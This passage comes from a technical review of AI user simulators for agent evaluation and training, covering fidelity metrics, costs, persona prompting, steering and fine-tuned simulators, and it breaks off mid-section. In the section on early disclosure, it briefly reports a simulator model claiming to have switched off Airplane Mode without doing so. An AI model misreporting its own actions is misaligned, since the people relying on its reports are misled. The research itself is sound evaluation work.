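Claude Opus 4.8 turned each task's instructions into four to eight yes-or-no criteria, each backed by an exact quotation from the instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the criteria, and Opus 4.8 then graded the conversations from transcripts that did not name the simulator. The score is

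fidelity = conversations in which the user met every applicable criterion ÷ all scored conversations

This standard is strict because a conversation fails if the simulator breaks even one instruction. Tasks had 5.7 criteria on average. If a simulator met each one 97% of the time, independently of the others, its fidelity would be about 0.97^5.7 = 0.84.

| Simulated user | Weights | Cost per conversation | Agent's average reward | Fidelity |
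|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Commercial | $0.1841 | 0.784 | 0.778 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Commercial | $0.0558 | 0.796 | 0.864 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Open | $0.0249 | 0.779 | 0.612 |
| Gemma-31B | Open | $0.0175 | 0.737 | 0.845 |
| Gemma-26B | Open | $0.0147 | 0.720 | 0.759 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Commercial | $0.0144 | 0.644 | 0.599 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Commercial | $0.0063 | 0.720 | 0.752 |

The agent's average reward ranged from 0.644 to 0.796 when only the model simulating the customer changed. Excluding GPT-5.4-mini halves that range to 7.6 points, close to the nine points that Seshadri and colleagues found with four simulators. The choice of simulator mattered most in retail, where the agent's success rate ranged from 58.8% to 88.6%, and least in banking, where the agent succeeded less than half the time with every simulator.

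The simulated user broke at least one instruction in 24.4% of the conversations in which the agent succeeded. On the telecom tasks, the agent succeeded 94.7% of the time with either Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1-mini as the user, but the fidelity score was 0.474 for Claude and 0.737 for GPT-4.1-mini.

### Early disclosure and false claims

The most common fault was giving information too early, which Jain and Sandhu counted 480 times, compared with 134 cases of straying from the goal. Qwen3.6-35B, for example, gave a name and number in its opening message, before the agent had asked who was calling: "I'm John Smith, by the way. My number is 555-123-2002." *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) includes a conversation in which GPT-4.1 plays the same John Smith correctly, first describing the missing signal and giving the phone number only when the agent asks.

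Some simulators also reported actions they had not taken. Gemma-26B wrote "I'm turning off this Airplane Mode now" without using the tool that turns it off, and the phone stayed in airplane mode. The agent still earned full reward for that conversation, presumably because the phone was fixed later.

Early disclosure has little effect on the reward because the program checks the final state of the database or phone and, in some tasks, whether the agent gave the customer the required information. Neither check depends on whether the customer gave a number before or after the agent asked for it. When Jain and Sandhu compared conversations with the same simulator in the same domain, the agent's success rate with early disclosure was 4.3 points lower on average, but 3.3 points higher in the median comparison. When the simulator strayed from the goal, the success rate was 51.5 points lower on average.

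Yet early disclosure does change what the agent practises. In successful conversations, the agent made 1.06 fewer tool calls and asked 0.26 fewer questions when the user had disclosed something early. Simulators may tend to disclose early in tasks that need less work anyway, which could explain some of this difference, but the direction was the same for all seven simulators.

Those missing steps affect what an agent learns through reinforcement learning. Suppose the agent succeeds in six of eight attempts at a task. With GRPO, the training method described earlier, each success has an advantage of about 0.5, whether the agent asked for the facts or the customer volunteered them. Training therefore reinforces both kinds of success equally. If the simulated customer nearly always volunteers the facts, the agent has few chances to learn that asking helps. Jain and Sandhu didn't train an agent,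 so they didn't test how much harm this does.

### The cost of a training run

Small differences in price add up over a training run. Jain and Sandhu work out the cost of one pass through 1,000 prompts with 64 conversations each, or 64,000 conversations. At the prices in the table, the simulated user alone would cost:

- Gemma-31B: 64,000 × $0.0175 ≈ $1,100
- Gemini 3.5 Flash: 64,000 × $0.0558 ≈ $3,600
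- Claude Sonnet 4.6: 64,000 × $0.1841 ≈ $11,800

Sixty-four conversations per prompt is a lot compared with the eight used in the training run in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*. Using eight would reduce the three totals to about $140, $450 and $1,470. These totals exclude the agent's cost. When Barres and colleagues used GPT-4.1 in both roles in 2025, the simulated user cost $0.059 per task and the agent $0.086.

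Nearly all the text that the developer pays for is text the simulator reads. Gemma-31B processed 43,696 tokens of prompt per conversation and wrote only 461, because each new message requires the model to read the instructions and the whole conversation again. Suppose the instructions take up 2,000 tokens and each exchange adds 200. Over 15 turns, the model reads

15 × 2,000 + 200 × (0 + 1 + … + 14) = 30,000 + 21,000 = 51,000 tokens

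Over 30 turns it would read 147,000, nearly three times as many. Following instructions can therefore make a conversation more expensive, since a simulated customer who waits for questions makes it longer. Among the seven simulators, those with higher fidelity tended to have longer conversations (a correlation of 0.955).

More expensive simulators, however, did not reliably follow their instructions better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost over ten times as much as the open-weight Gemma-31B but had a lower fidelity score. Qwen3.6-35B and GPT-5.4-mini were also poor value, since another simulator was cheaper and had a higher fidelity score.

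Jain and Sandhu recommend choosing the cheapest simulator that reaches the required fidelity. By their figures, that is Gemma-31B for a requirement of 0.84 and Gemini 3.5 Flash for 0.86. Their data are not precise enough to support that distinction. Each simulator played each task only once, so the margin of error on the difference between the two is about 5 points, and Gemini leads by only 1.9.

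The best choice also depends on the task and on which faults matter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest fidelity of any model on the banking tasks, 0.885, but its average was middling because of the telecom tasks. If early disclosure doesn't count as a fault, Qwen3.6-35B rises from sixth place to third and Gemma-26B falls from fourth to last.

### Errors found by human reviewers

Barres and colleagues had two people check each conversation for the simulated user's mistakes. The reviewers separated harmless errors from critical ones, which make it impossible for the agent to succeed. GPT-4.1 played both the user and the agent.

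| Tasks | Conversations | With any user error | With a critical user error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 47% | 13% |
| Retail | 50 | 40% | 12% |
| Telecom | 50 | 16% | 6% |

At these rates, even a perfect agent would fail about one airline task in eight. In one retail conversation, the customer confirmed a change to an order and ended the conversation in the same message, before the agent could make the change.

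Barres and colleagues attribute the low error rate in telecoms to the customer's tools, which limit what the customer can do and report. Jain and Sandhu found the opposite pattern, with fidelity across the seven simulators averaging 0.55 on telecom tasks and about 0.8 in each of the other domains. Early disclosure, such as volunteering a phone number, probably explains the difference. All eight telecom errors that the human reviewers recorded were cases of ending the conversation too soon, so the reviewers seem not to have counted a volunteered phone number as an error, although their rules forbid it.

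Newer simulators make few critical errors. *τ-Knowledge* (2026), which introduced the banking tasks, used GPT-5.2 as the customer, and reviewers found critical errors in 4 of 194 conversations. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a test of agents that use everyday apps, reports 4 wrong replies out of 312. At that rate per reply, a ten-reply conversation would have about a 12% chance of containing a mistake.

### How reliable the fidelity score is

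Opus 4.8 both wrote and applied the criteria, so if it misread an instruction, it could repeat the mistake when grading. In a small human check, one of the two researchers read ten tasks in full and reviewed another 50 criteria and verdicts.

Jain and Sandhu also checked the conversations without a language model, using records of the customer's tools. In 54 of 658 telecom conversations, the customer never made a change to the phone that the task required. Opus 4.8 had passed 23 of those 54 on every criterion. Counting all 54 as failures would lower the simulators' telecom scores by 1 to 7 points without changing their ranking.

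Early disclosure may be especially hard for a model to grade. *ARGUS* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared a different grader, Qwen3-235B, with human reviewers on a similar set of faults. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the grader's agreement with the reviewers was 0.81 overall but 0.60 on the category that includes early disclosure. The reviewers' agreement with one another on that category was 0.83.

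Zheng and colleagues also found that with ordinary simulators, the user committed a violation in 48 to 61% of the agent's successes. This doesn't contradict the 24.4%, because their simulators were mostly weaker and their criteria different, and it confirms that the problem is common.

Another way to test a score is to plant faults in the simulated users and see whether the score drops. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested three existing sets of measures this way, and they detected only five or six of ten planted faults. Their combined scores rose when simulated users were told to accept broken work. Jain and Sandhu's score was not among the three, and they did not test it with planted faults themselves.

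The use of a single agent is a bigger limitation, because how closely a simulator follows its instructions depends partly on how the agent writes. In *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows*, Teja, Talur and colleagues (2026) had the open-weight model Qwen3-235B simulate users with 500 sets of travel plans, each with options to try in a fixed order. When the agent said only which booking had succeeded or failed, the simulated user followed its plan exactly in 62.8% of conversations. This rose to 92.8% when the agent also repeated the details of the attempt, which in effect kept track of the plan for the simulated user. With the less informative agent, one simulated user gave up on booking a taxi after trying three of the five car models on its list. The fidelity scores with GPT-5.5 might therefore change with a terser or wordier agent.

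### Making simulators more obedient

Teja and colleagues got better results by having the simulator note, before each message, what it had tried, what had happened and what to do next. Averaged over five styles of assistant, the share of conversations that followed the plan rose from 80.0% to 93.5%, and the assistant's style made much less difference. The results depended heavily on the details of the prompt. With one of the terse assistants, repeating the full instructions at every turn lowered the share from 72.6% to 64.2%. Notes that listed the options but not the outcomes lowered it to 35.0%, because the simulator often booked a taxi and then kept asking for the other options. Even the full method made a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, perform worse.

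Zheng and colleagues moved the notes into a separate program, much like the agenda in Schatzmann and colleagues' 2007 simulator. The language model adds, changes or removes items on a to-do list, then writes its message from the list. On retail tasks, this raised Qwen3-235B's score on their own 100-point measure of obedience from 73.1 to 91.3, and the cost per conversation from $0.0024 to $0.0123.

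Neither method stops a simulator from revealing a fact in its prompt too soon. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026) proposes releasing information in stages, depending on how the agent behaves. Developers can also screen finished conversations. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test for voice agents, screens for five kinds of simulated-user error that could spoil the result.

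For large training runs, fine-tuning a small model to follow instructions may be the cheapest option. Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to use their list, with GPT-5.1 grading the smaller model's steps. The trained model scored 85.8 on the retail tasks at about $0.001 per conversation. At that price, the 64,000 conversations in the earlier example would cost about $62, plus the cost of training the simulator.

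## Assistants trained against different simulated users and tested on people

A simulated user may write like a person or follow its instructions closely and still do little to improve an assistant trained against it. The direct test is to train assistants against different simulated users and ask people which assistant they prefer. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test with 283 participants. Training against a model fine-tuned on real users' messages brought a modest improvement, while training against a model that was only prompted to play a user brought no detectable improvement.

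### Four simulated users and one training method

Every assistant in the main experiment started as Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. The researchers trained each one with GRPO, and the same two open-weight graders scored every finished conversation for helpfulness from 0 to 10. Only the simulated user differed. It always ran on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and had an aim that the assistant didn't know, such as making a text more concise. There were four versions:

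- **Plain prompt:** The model plays the user and writes every message. The prompt already tells it to be vague, make little effort and get things wrong now and then. It comes from *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025), an earlier experiment with a better outcome.
- **Real first message:** The prompt is the same, but each conversation opens with a message that a person once sent to ChatGPT.
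- **Personas:** Conversations also open with a real message. The prompt then describes either the usual user or one who is impatient, makes many typing errors or wanders off the subject.
- **Fine-tuned:** The researchers trained the model on the users' side of about 269,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with ChatGPT. Its conversations open with a real message too.

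Fine-tuning the simulator took 120 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). Training an assistant took about 600 GPU-hours and used roughly 100,000 simulated conversations. The simulator is therefore a fairly small part of the total cost for anyone who already has the conversations to train it on.

### The user as the environment

In reinforcement learning, the environment is whatever determines the next situation after the model acts. In a conversation, that is mostly the user. The probability of a whole conversation is a product of two kinds of terms:

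P(conversation) = product over all turns of P(user's message | conversation so far) × P(assistant's reply | conversation so far)

Training changes only the assistant's terms. The simulator fixes the others, and with them the situations in which the assistant gets any practice.

Suppose that 20% of real people's follow-up messages are awkward in some way, for example because the person has changed their mind or misread the last reply. A simulated user sends such a message only 1% of the time. In a conversation with four follow-ups, the chance of at least one awkward message is

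- with people: 1 − 0.80⁴ = 59%
- with the simulated user: 1 − 0.99⁴ = 4%

The assistant would meet a situation in most real conversations that it had met in one training conversation out of 25.

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, derive a limit on the damage. Let δ be the difference between the simulator's and real people's probabilities for the next message, and let R be the largest possible reward per turn. The mismatch between simulated and real conversations grows by at most δ with each turn, because an early difference carries over into everything that follows. Over *H* turns, the assistant's total reward with people can therefore differ from its total reward in simulation by at most

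R × δ × (1 + 2 + … + *H*) = R × δ × *H*(*H* + 1) ÷ 2

The multiplier is 15 for five turns and 55 for ten, so doubling the number of turns nearly quadruples the limit. This limit is a worst case and assumes a reward at every turn. If the only reward comes at the end, as in Suh and colleagues' experiment, the same argument gives a limit of R × δ × *H*, which doubles when the number of turns doubles.

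### Results with people and on WildBench

Participants in the human test wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement on a topic they chose from a list. Two assistants replied side by side for at least five turns. The participant picked the better reply each time, and the conversation continued from there. At least 90 people compared each pair of assistants.

The researchers also used WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations that they had kept out of the training data. Each assistant writes only the last reply in a conversation, and three commercial models vote on whether that reply meets each item on a checklist written for the conversation. The assistant whose reply meets more items wins.

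| Simulated user in training | Wins against the untrained assistant, people | Wins against the untrained assistant, WildBench | Checklist items met |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | – | – | 51.1% |
| Plain prompt | 50.6% | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Real first message | not tested | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| Personas | not tested | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| Fine-tuned | 58.1% | 68.4% | 61.5% |

Ties count as half a win. The margin of error is about 4 points for the human results and 3 for WildBench. People also preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the one trained with the plain prompt, in 57.3% of comparisons. They often called the first assistant's replies personal and attentive to context, though some found them too long. Several described the assistant trained with the plain prompt as thorough but stiff, with too many bullet points.

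A win rate of 58% is a real but modest gain, since people still chose the untrained assistant about four times in ten. The human test also doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because the fine-tuned simulator's conversations opened with a real message, while the plain-prompted model wrote its own. On WildBench, using real first messages accounts for 4.5 of the 13 points between those two versions, so perhaps a third of the advantage is unrelated to fine-tuning.

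WildBench probably overstates the benefit of the fine-tuned simulator, because its conversations come from the same collection as the simulator's training data. The human test doesn't have that problem, so its smaller gain is the better guide. Suh and colleagues trained only one assistant per simulator, so the margins of error don't include random variation between training runs. But when they repeated the WildBench test with an even smaller assistant of 1.5 billion weights, the four win rates were almost the same as before, at 54.9%, 57.9%, 60.2% and 67.0%.

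The benefit depended on the task. Compared with the plain prompt, training with the fine-tuned simulator raised the share of checklist items met by 12.9 points in creative writing, 11.8 in role playing and 10.2 in editing. The difference was not statistically significant in mathematics and coding, where tasks usually have a right answer and require skills that a small model doesn't gain by practising with a more realistic user.

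### Personas and larger models

Persona prompts are a popular way to make simulated users more varied, but they made little difference here. The assistant trained with personas beat the one trained with real first messages alone in 51.0% of WildBench comparisons, which is well within the margin of error of an even split. It did somewhat better in conversations with the fine-tuned simulator, where the graders gave it 80.3 points out of 100 and the other assistant 78.2.

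Personas also complicate GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task. If one attempt had an impatient user and another an easy-going one, the difference in reward would partly reflect the users' temperaments. The researchers therefore gave every attempt in a group the same persona.

A stronger role-playing model didn't help much either. Assistants trained against models prompted with personas had a win rate over the untrained assistant of 61.3% with the original Qwen2.5-14B, 60.0% with the newer Qwen3-14B and 63.3% with Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuned simulators with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights gave 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0%. Nearly all of that gain came between 14 and 32 billion weights, but even the smallest fine-tuned simulator gave a higher win rate than the largest prompted one. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger model writes more fluently without writing more like a user. If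 so, prompting a better commercial model might not solve the problem, although 32 billion weights is small by commercial standards.

The researchers also found that simulators tended to produce better assistants when their messages were similar to real ones in length and meaning, and when they ended conversations at the point where people would have. Role-playing models almost never ended a conversation. Average word length and capitalisation had no clear connection with how good the assistants were, so an index that averages many such measures could give high scores to simulators that don't produce better assistants.

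### Conversations with an unfamiliar user

An assistant might do well in training only because it has learned what one particular simulator responds to. To find out, Suh and colleagues paired each assistant with simulators it had not trained with. One was a second fine-tuned model, built from later WildChat conversations with other versions of ChatGPT. Scores are out of 100:

| User in the test | Untrained | Trained with plain prompt | Trained with personas | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
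|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with the plain prompt gained 20 points with the simulator used in its training, but only 12 with either fine-tuned user. A developer who tested it only on that simulator would have judged it as good as the best assistant in the experiment. The assistant trained on real first messages also fell further behind as the conversation went on with a fine-tuned user, while the gap stayed about the same with a role-playing user.

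Twelve points is still a large gain, but people noticed no improvement. The same two graders supplied both the training rewards and the scores in this table, so part of every gain may come from assistants learning what these graders reward. The comparison between assistants is therefore more informative than the size of any one gain.

### Training without a simulated user

A developer with enough real conversations to fine-tune a simulator could train the assistant on them directly. Suh and colleagues tried this by having the assistant write one reply at a time to real conversation histories, with the same graders and algorithm. On WildBench, this assistant did about as well as the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator (a 49.3% win rate between the two) and better than those trained with any of the role-playing simulators.

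WildBench favours this method because the benchmark also scores single replies to real conversation histories. In full conversations with the five simulated users, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher. Training on single replies doesn't reward an assistant for asking a question that only helps two turns later. Still, a lead of two points is a weak reason to build a simulator, and the researchers didn't test the simpler method on people.

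### When a simple prompt was enough

Wu and colleagues had already trained an assistant, Llama-3.1-8B, with a commercial model, GPT-4o-mini, prompted to simulate the user. In a test with 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant's help, the trained version raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4% compared with the untrained one. Prompting the untrained model to ask more questions worked less well than training, and some participants complained that it kept asking the same ones.

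Suh and colleagues used the same writing tasks as Wu and colleagues and borrowed their role-playing prompt and the format of their human test, but the outcome was different. Differences in the rewards and the size of the assistants may explain why. Wu and colleagues simulated the next few turns after each possible reply and scored the resulting conversation. The score combined success at the task (for documents, similarity to a real article), a penalty for length and a model's rating of how engaging the assistant was. A good clarifying question could therefore earn a high reward even if the simulated user answered it unrealistically. Suh and colleagues used a general helpfulness score, and their assistant was less than half the size.

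The more specific reward probably made up for the crude simulator, but neither study varied the reward and the simulator together. Wu and colleagues also had no fine-tuned simulator for comparison, so their assistant might have done even better with one. *UserRL* (2025) also reports that agents trained with simulated users did well with other simulated users and, in some tests, with real ones.

A later experiment in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* found only a small difference between simulators. It trained a 1.5-billion-weight assistant and measured the share of WildBench checklist items met:

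- untrained: 28.8%
- trained with a prompted simulator: 39.8%
- trained with a fine-tuned simulator: 40.6%
- trained with a fine-tuned simulator that also rates each reply: 41.1 to 41.4%

The assistant trained against the prompted simulator gained 11 points, compared with 12 for the one trained against the fine-tuned simulator. In Suh and colleagues' test with an assistant of the same size, a prompted simulator given real first messages produced less than half the gain of a fine-tuned one. The later experiment used much smaller simulators, with 4 billion weights, and rewarded every turn instead of the whole conversation. Either difference could explain the discrepancy. The grader evidently mattered more than the simulated user, since early trials with a weaker grader brought hardly any improvement. No people tested these assistants.

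### Matching the simulator to the test

Wang and colleagues propose calibrating the simulator by fine-tuning it on conversations before the assistant trains with it. They compared this with a prompted simulator on two tasks, mathematics and editing, using the open-weight Gemma-3-4B as the assistant. The mathematics score is the share of correct final answers, and the editing score measures overlap with a target document.

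| Training | Mathematics | Editing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 32.2 |
| Fixed conversation histories | 85.0% | 33.8 |
| Prompted simulator | 89.3% | 26.1 |
| Calibrated simulator | 91.5% | 34.6 |

For mathematics, the prompted simulator was good enough, since calibration added 2.2 points, less than the typical variation between repeated runs. The reward there depended on whether the final answer was correct, which a too-agreeable user can't change. But training with the prompted simulator made the assistant worse at editing. Wang and colleagues observed that prompted simulators accepted faulty work and gave away parts of the solution, so the assistant probably learned to rely on help that the test user didn't offer.

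The paper presents calibration as a way to match human behaviour, but the calibration conversations came from another language model, Qwen3-235B, playing the user. The same model played the user in the final test and judged the mathematics answers. The experiment is good evidence that an assistant does better when the simulated user in training resembles the one in the test, but it doesn't show whether either resembles a person.

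### A commercial model as the training user

All of Suh and colleagues' simulators were open-weight models, and a leading commercial model might play a user better. The closest comparison is in *MIMESIS*, which used the same algorithm to train one agent with GPT-5.5 as the user and another with a 9-billion-weight model built to simulate users. It then tested both agents on the eight kinds of task from *UserRL*, three of which were new to them, with nine simulated users that neither agent had trained with.

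The agent trained with the small simulator scored higher with all nine test users, which were all language models. Its lead ranged from 1.5 to 4.6 points, and it averaged 29.5 against 26.1. It scored higher even with GPT-5.6, which is closely related to GPT-5.5, the model used to train the other agent. The comparison doesn't include the untrained agent, so it is unclear how much training with GPT-5.5 had helped. Suh and colleagues did test with people, but only on English writing tasks with a 3-billion-parameter assistant. None of these studies included a human comparison between an assistant trained with a leading 2026 commercial model and one trained with a purpose-built simulator.

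## What it takes to build a simulated user that behaves like a person

Assistant models are trained to be helpful, explicit and complete, which makes it hard for them to play a customer who leaves things out or gives up. A developer can tell a model to behave like such a customer, but the result is often a caricature that differs from model to model. Training a model on real people's messages can work better, but it requires data that many developers don't have.

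### Why an assistant makes a poor user

Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, found signs of this conflict inside Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model. They had it reflect on 720 real conversations, once from the user's point of view and once from the assistant's, and recorded its activations (the numbers a model calculates as it processes text). They then subtracted the average activations for the assistant's point of view from the average for the user's. This cancels out what the two have in common, such as the topic, and leaves a direction that represents the user's role.

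They then added this direction to the activations while the model wrote requests to an assistant, a technique called steering. Without steering, the model asked for help with flat-pack furniture by telling the assistant to review the manual, organise the parts and guide it through each step. With steering, it said hello and asked for guidance. Its average score for sounding like a user rose from 1.5 to 3.8 out of 5. Most of the 20 assistant traits they tested were modestly opposed to this direction, especially being accommodating, rational and cooperative. In long conversations, the activations also drifted away from the user's role, which may be why simulated users start to sound like assistants again.

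More steering doesn't make the user more realistic, however. In a maths-tutoring test, the model played a struggling student:

| Share of the student's messages containing | People | Model without steering | Model with strong steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | 33.7% | 39.4% | 57.2% |
| A misunderstanding | 21.5% | 3.6% | 18.9% |
| A mistake | 9.7% | 12.7% | 24.7% |
| A clarifying question | 37.1% | 75.1% | 73.2% |

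Strong steering brought misunderstandings close to the human rate but made doubt and mistakes far too common. The model still asked twice as many questions as people did, and it expressed the traits of individual students less clearly. Steering requires access to the model's activations, so a developer can't do it through an ordinary API.

### The work, in order

A developer who wants a realistic user can work through the following steps and stop when the result is good enough for the job:

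1. Write a role prompt that tells the model it is the customer.
2. Add the private facts, such as the order number and the outcome the customer would accept.
3. Set rules for when to reveal each fact and when to end the conversation, including when to give up.
4. Write personas so that customers differ in temperament and style.
5. Collect real conversations that show how customers write and behave.
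6. Fine-tune a model on the customers' side of those conversations.
7. Use reinforcement learning to reward behaviour that imitation alone doesn't reliably produce.
8. Have people do some of the same tasks, and compare both their messages and the agent's success rate with the simulated ones.

Everything up to the personas goes into a prompt, so it works even with a commercial model that outsiders can't fine-tune.

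### Where prompting stops working

The instructions for τ-bench's customers include moods as well as facts. Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *RealUserSim*, examined how different models act on them. Told that the customer was extremely distraught, Llama-3-70B wrote stage directions for sobbing and choking back tears. GPT-4o wrote, "I'm really upset right now." The researchers then removed the instructions about mood and manner and compared the messages:

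| Simulated user | Measure | With mood instructions | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | Acted-out gestures | 8.6% | 0.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Acted-out gestures | 19.4% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | Words of frustration | 16.7% | 2.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | Average message length | 1,218 characters | 514 characters |
| GPT-4o | Words of frustration | 1.2% | 0.9% |

If a developer strengthens a prompt until GPT-4o sounds annoyed, the same prompt will probably produce a tirade from GPT-5-mini. Developers therefore need to retune the prompt and recheck the simulator whenever the underlying model changes.

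On the retail tasks, removing the mood instructions raised the agent's success rate with all six models tested, by between 1.8 and 16.7 points. Zhu and colleagues conclude that these instructions make the tasks artificially difficult. Exaggerated wording can't be the whole reason, because the rise was largest with GPT-4o, whose wording hardly changed, and among the smallest with GPT-5-mini, which wrote far longer messages when given the instructions. Some of the instructions also tell the customer to be insistent, so removing them may have made the customer easier to satisfy.

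The effects of small adjustments are also hard to control. When Seshadri and colleagues asked the simulated user to use words such as "please" and "sorry" sparingly, 11 of their 18 tasks changed difficulty level. The agent's simulated success rates moved closer to the real ones for AAVE speakers and for Indian and Kenyan participants, but further from them for Standard American English speakers and for Nigerian participants.

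Numerical personality settings don't usually change behaviour in proportion to the number either. *From Business Metrics to Behavioral Personas* (2026) reports that they often had large effects, but only 19% of the combinations of setting and behaviour showed a strong linear relationship. Personas can also affect unrelated behaviour. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026), personas with a particular attitude to risk changed answers to questions that weren't about risk. Stating a default for everything other than risk usually prevented this, but forbidding it seldom did.

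Detailed prompts can even make simulated users more alike. In *Controllable User Simulation* (2026), those given a persona and a goal scored 0.73 on a measure of behavioural variety, compared with 1.04 for people.

### Personas copied from real users

Examples from a real person can show a model how far to take a trait, which an invented persona leaves unspecified. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o read the chats of 7,275 people in WildChat and write up to 15 instructions for imitating each one, with quotations from that person's messages. One instruction was to show hesitation with "hmm" or "ahh", and its examples included "hmm i think the older people".

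GPT-4o then played the users in 600 conversations, with and without these profiles. It also judged whether each simulated user matched the real one in five respects: technical knowledge, personality, writing style, sharing of information and pace. With profiles, the average match rate rose from 24.2% to 45.3%. Most of the starting figure came from technical knowledge, which matched 93% of the time with or without a profile. Across the other four respects, the average rose from 7% to 33%, so a detailed description of a real person helped a lot, but the simulated users still failed to match the real ones about two-thirds of the time.

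On τ-bench, the copied habits sometimes interfered with the task. One customer with a terse profile asked the agent to cancel the reservations "as listed", and the agent cancelled four instead of two. Profiles lowered the agent's average success rate by 3.2 points on airline tasks and 3.5 on retail tasks. But when the researchers repeated the test with different profiles, each model's results varied by 6 to 8 points on average, so one run is not enough to measure such a small effect.

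### UserLM, HumanLM and DIAL

Fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour through training rather than describing the desired behaviour in a prompt. UserLM, a model from 2025, was fine-tuned on real chats to write the user's side. Each training conversation began with a short statement of what the user wanted, so a developer can direct the model towards a chosen task by supplying a similar statement.

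*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, a later paper led by UserLM's first author, shows how badly assistants predict what people write. It measures perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. On real users' messages, the assistant version of Gemma-3-27B had a perplexity of 15.3, compared with 3.3 for a version trained on users' messages. Even a trained model with only 4 billion weights reached 4.1.

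HumanLM (2026) trains the model to describe the user's state of mind before writing the reply, and rewards descriptions that fit what the real person went on to write. This is meant to stop the model from copying people's phrases while missing their point.

Both models did poorly in the study with 451 people. Zhou and colleagues report that UserLM-8B scored 62.0 and HumanLM-opinion 46.9 on the index of resemblance to real customers. Size doesn't explain the low scores, since Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary assistant model, scored 69.5. The two models trailed GPT-4o most in how they gave out information, where GPT-4o scored 84.4, UserLM-8B 50.8 and HumanLM-opinion 19.5.

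The likely reason is that their training doesn't match the test. People who chat with an assistant or comment on a post don't have a sheet of instructions, as a τ-bench customer does, so a model trained on their messages gets no practice in using one. UserLM-8B did better than GPT-4o at reacting to errors as people do (80.0 against 72.4), which a model can learn from chat logs.

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025), in *DIAL*, avoided the mismatch by training and testing their simulator on users of the same product, a mental-health chatbot named Ash. They fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on up to 160,000 real sessions. Then they trained a second model, the discriminator, to estimate the probability *p* that the user in a session is real. It updates this estimate after every message from the user, and each message earns

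reward = log(*p* after ÷ (1 − *p* after)) − log(*p* before ÷ (1 − *p* before))

If a message lowers the estimate from 50% to 20%, its reward is log(0.25) − log(1) ≈ −1.4. For the lowest-reward messages, the simulator writes eight alternatives, and training moves it towards those that look real and away from those that don't. Each round uses a new discriminator, trained on the latest simulator's faults.

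To find out whether simulated users would expose the same weaknesses as real ones, the researchers compared how often 14 versions of the chatbot failed with each kind of user. Team members also looked at pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and tried to pick the real one, where guessing would be right half the time.

| Simulated user | Correlation with real failure rates | Real session identified |
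|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.48 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | 0.63 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B, fine-tuned | 0.53 | 67% |
| After round 1 | 0.69 | 64% |
| After round 2 | 0.82 | 56% |
| After round 3 | 0.78 | 55% |

Fine-tuning alone brought the overall failure rate close to the real one, whereas prompted users were too compliant and exposed far fewer failures. But fine-tuning alone was no better than prompting at showing which versions failed most; that improvement came from the later rounds. These correlations are uncertain because there were only 14 versions, and the true value for round 2 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.94.

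### MIMESIS, step by step

*MIMESIS*, published by a team at Meta and two universities in October 2026, combines most of these ideas. The team started with Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion weights and trained them in three stages.

The first stage trained the model to predict the next thing a person wrote, using 21.2 million examples from 62 collections. This taught it to write like a user but also made it reason much less before responding. On one role-play test, the 9-billion-weight model's median reasoning length fell from 540 words to 56, and its accuracy fell from 60.7% to 25.7%.

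The second stage is meant to restore the reasoning. It uses 2,155 conversations whose users reported why they sent each message and what they thought of the replies. The model learns to write such thoughts privately before writing each message. On the same test, the finished model wrote a median of 583 words of reasoning and was 63.0% accurate.

The third stage is reinforcement learning on 24 tasks, one of which teaches difficult behaviour. To find out what real users do, GPT-5.6 went through the 2,155 conversations and sorted uncooperative behaviour into 13 types. The most common, with 285 cases, was judging an answer by a standard the user had never mentioned. Others included adding requirements late, refusing to answer a clarifying question and abandoning a request. The simulator then practises these behaviours in customer-support conversations, which GPT-5.5 scores:

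reward = (2 × behaviour shown + 1.5 × good timing + 1 × naturalness + 0.5 × consistency with the task) ÷ 5

If each part runs from 0 to 1, a conversation that contradicts the customer's facts but is otherwise perfect still scores 0.9. The reward halves if the simulator announces the behaviour instead of showing it, as the larger model did in 41% of its first attempts. A third of the practice conversations call for no special behaviour, and the trained models stayed cooperative in those. Adding the 13 behaviours raised the larger model's score on the τ-bench index from 73.9 to 80.2.

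The finished model did better than three leading commercial models on these overall measures:

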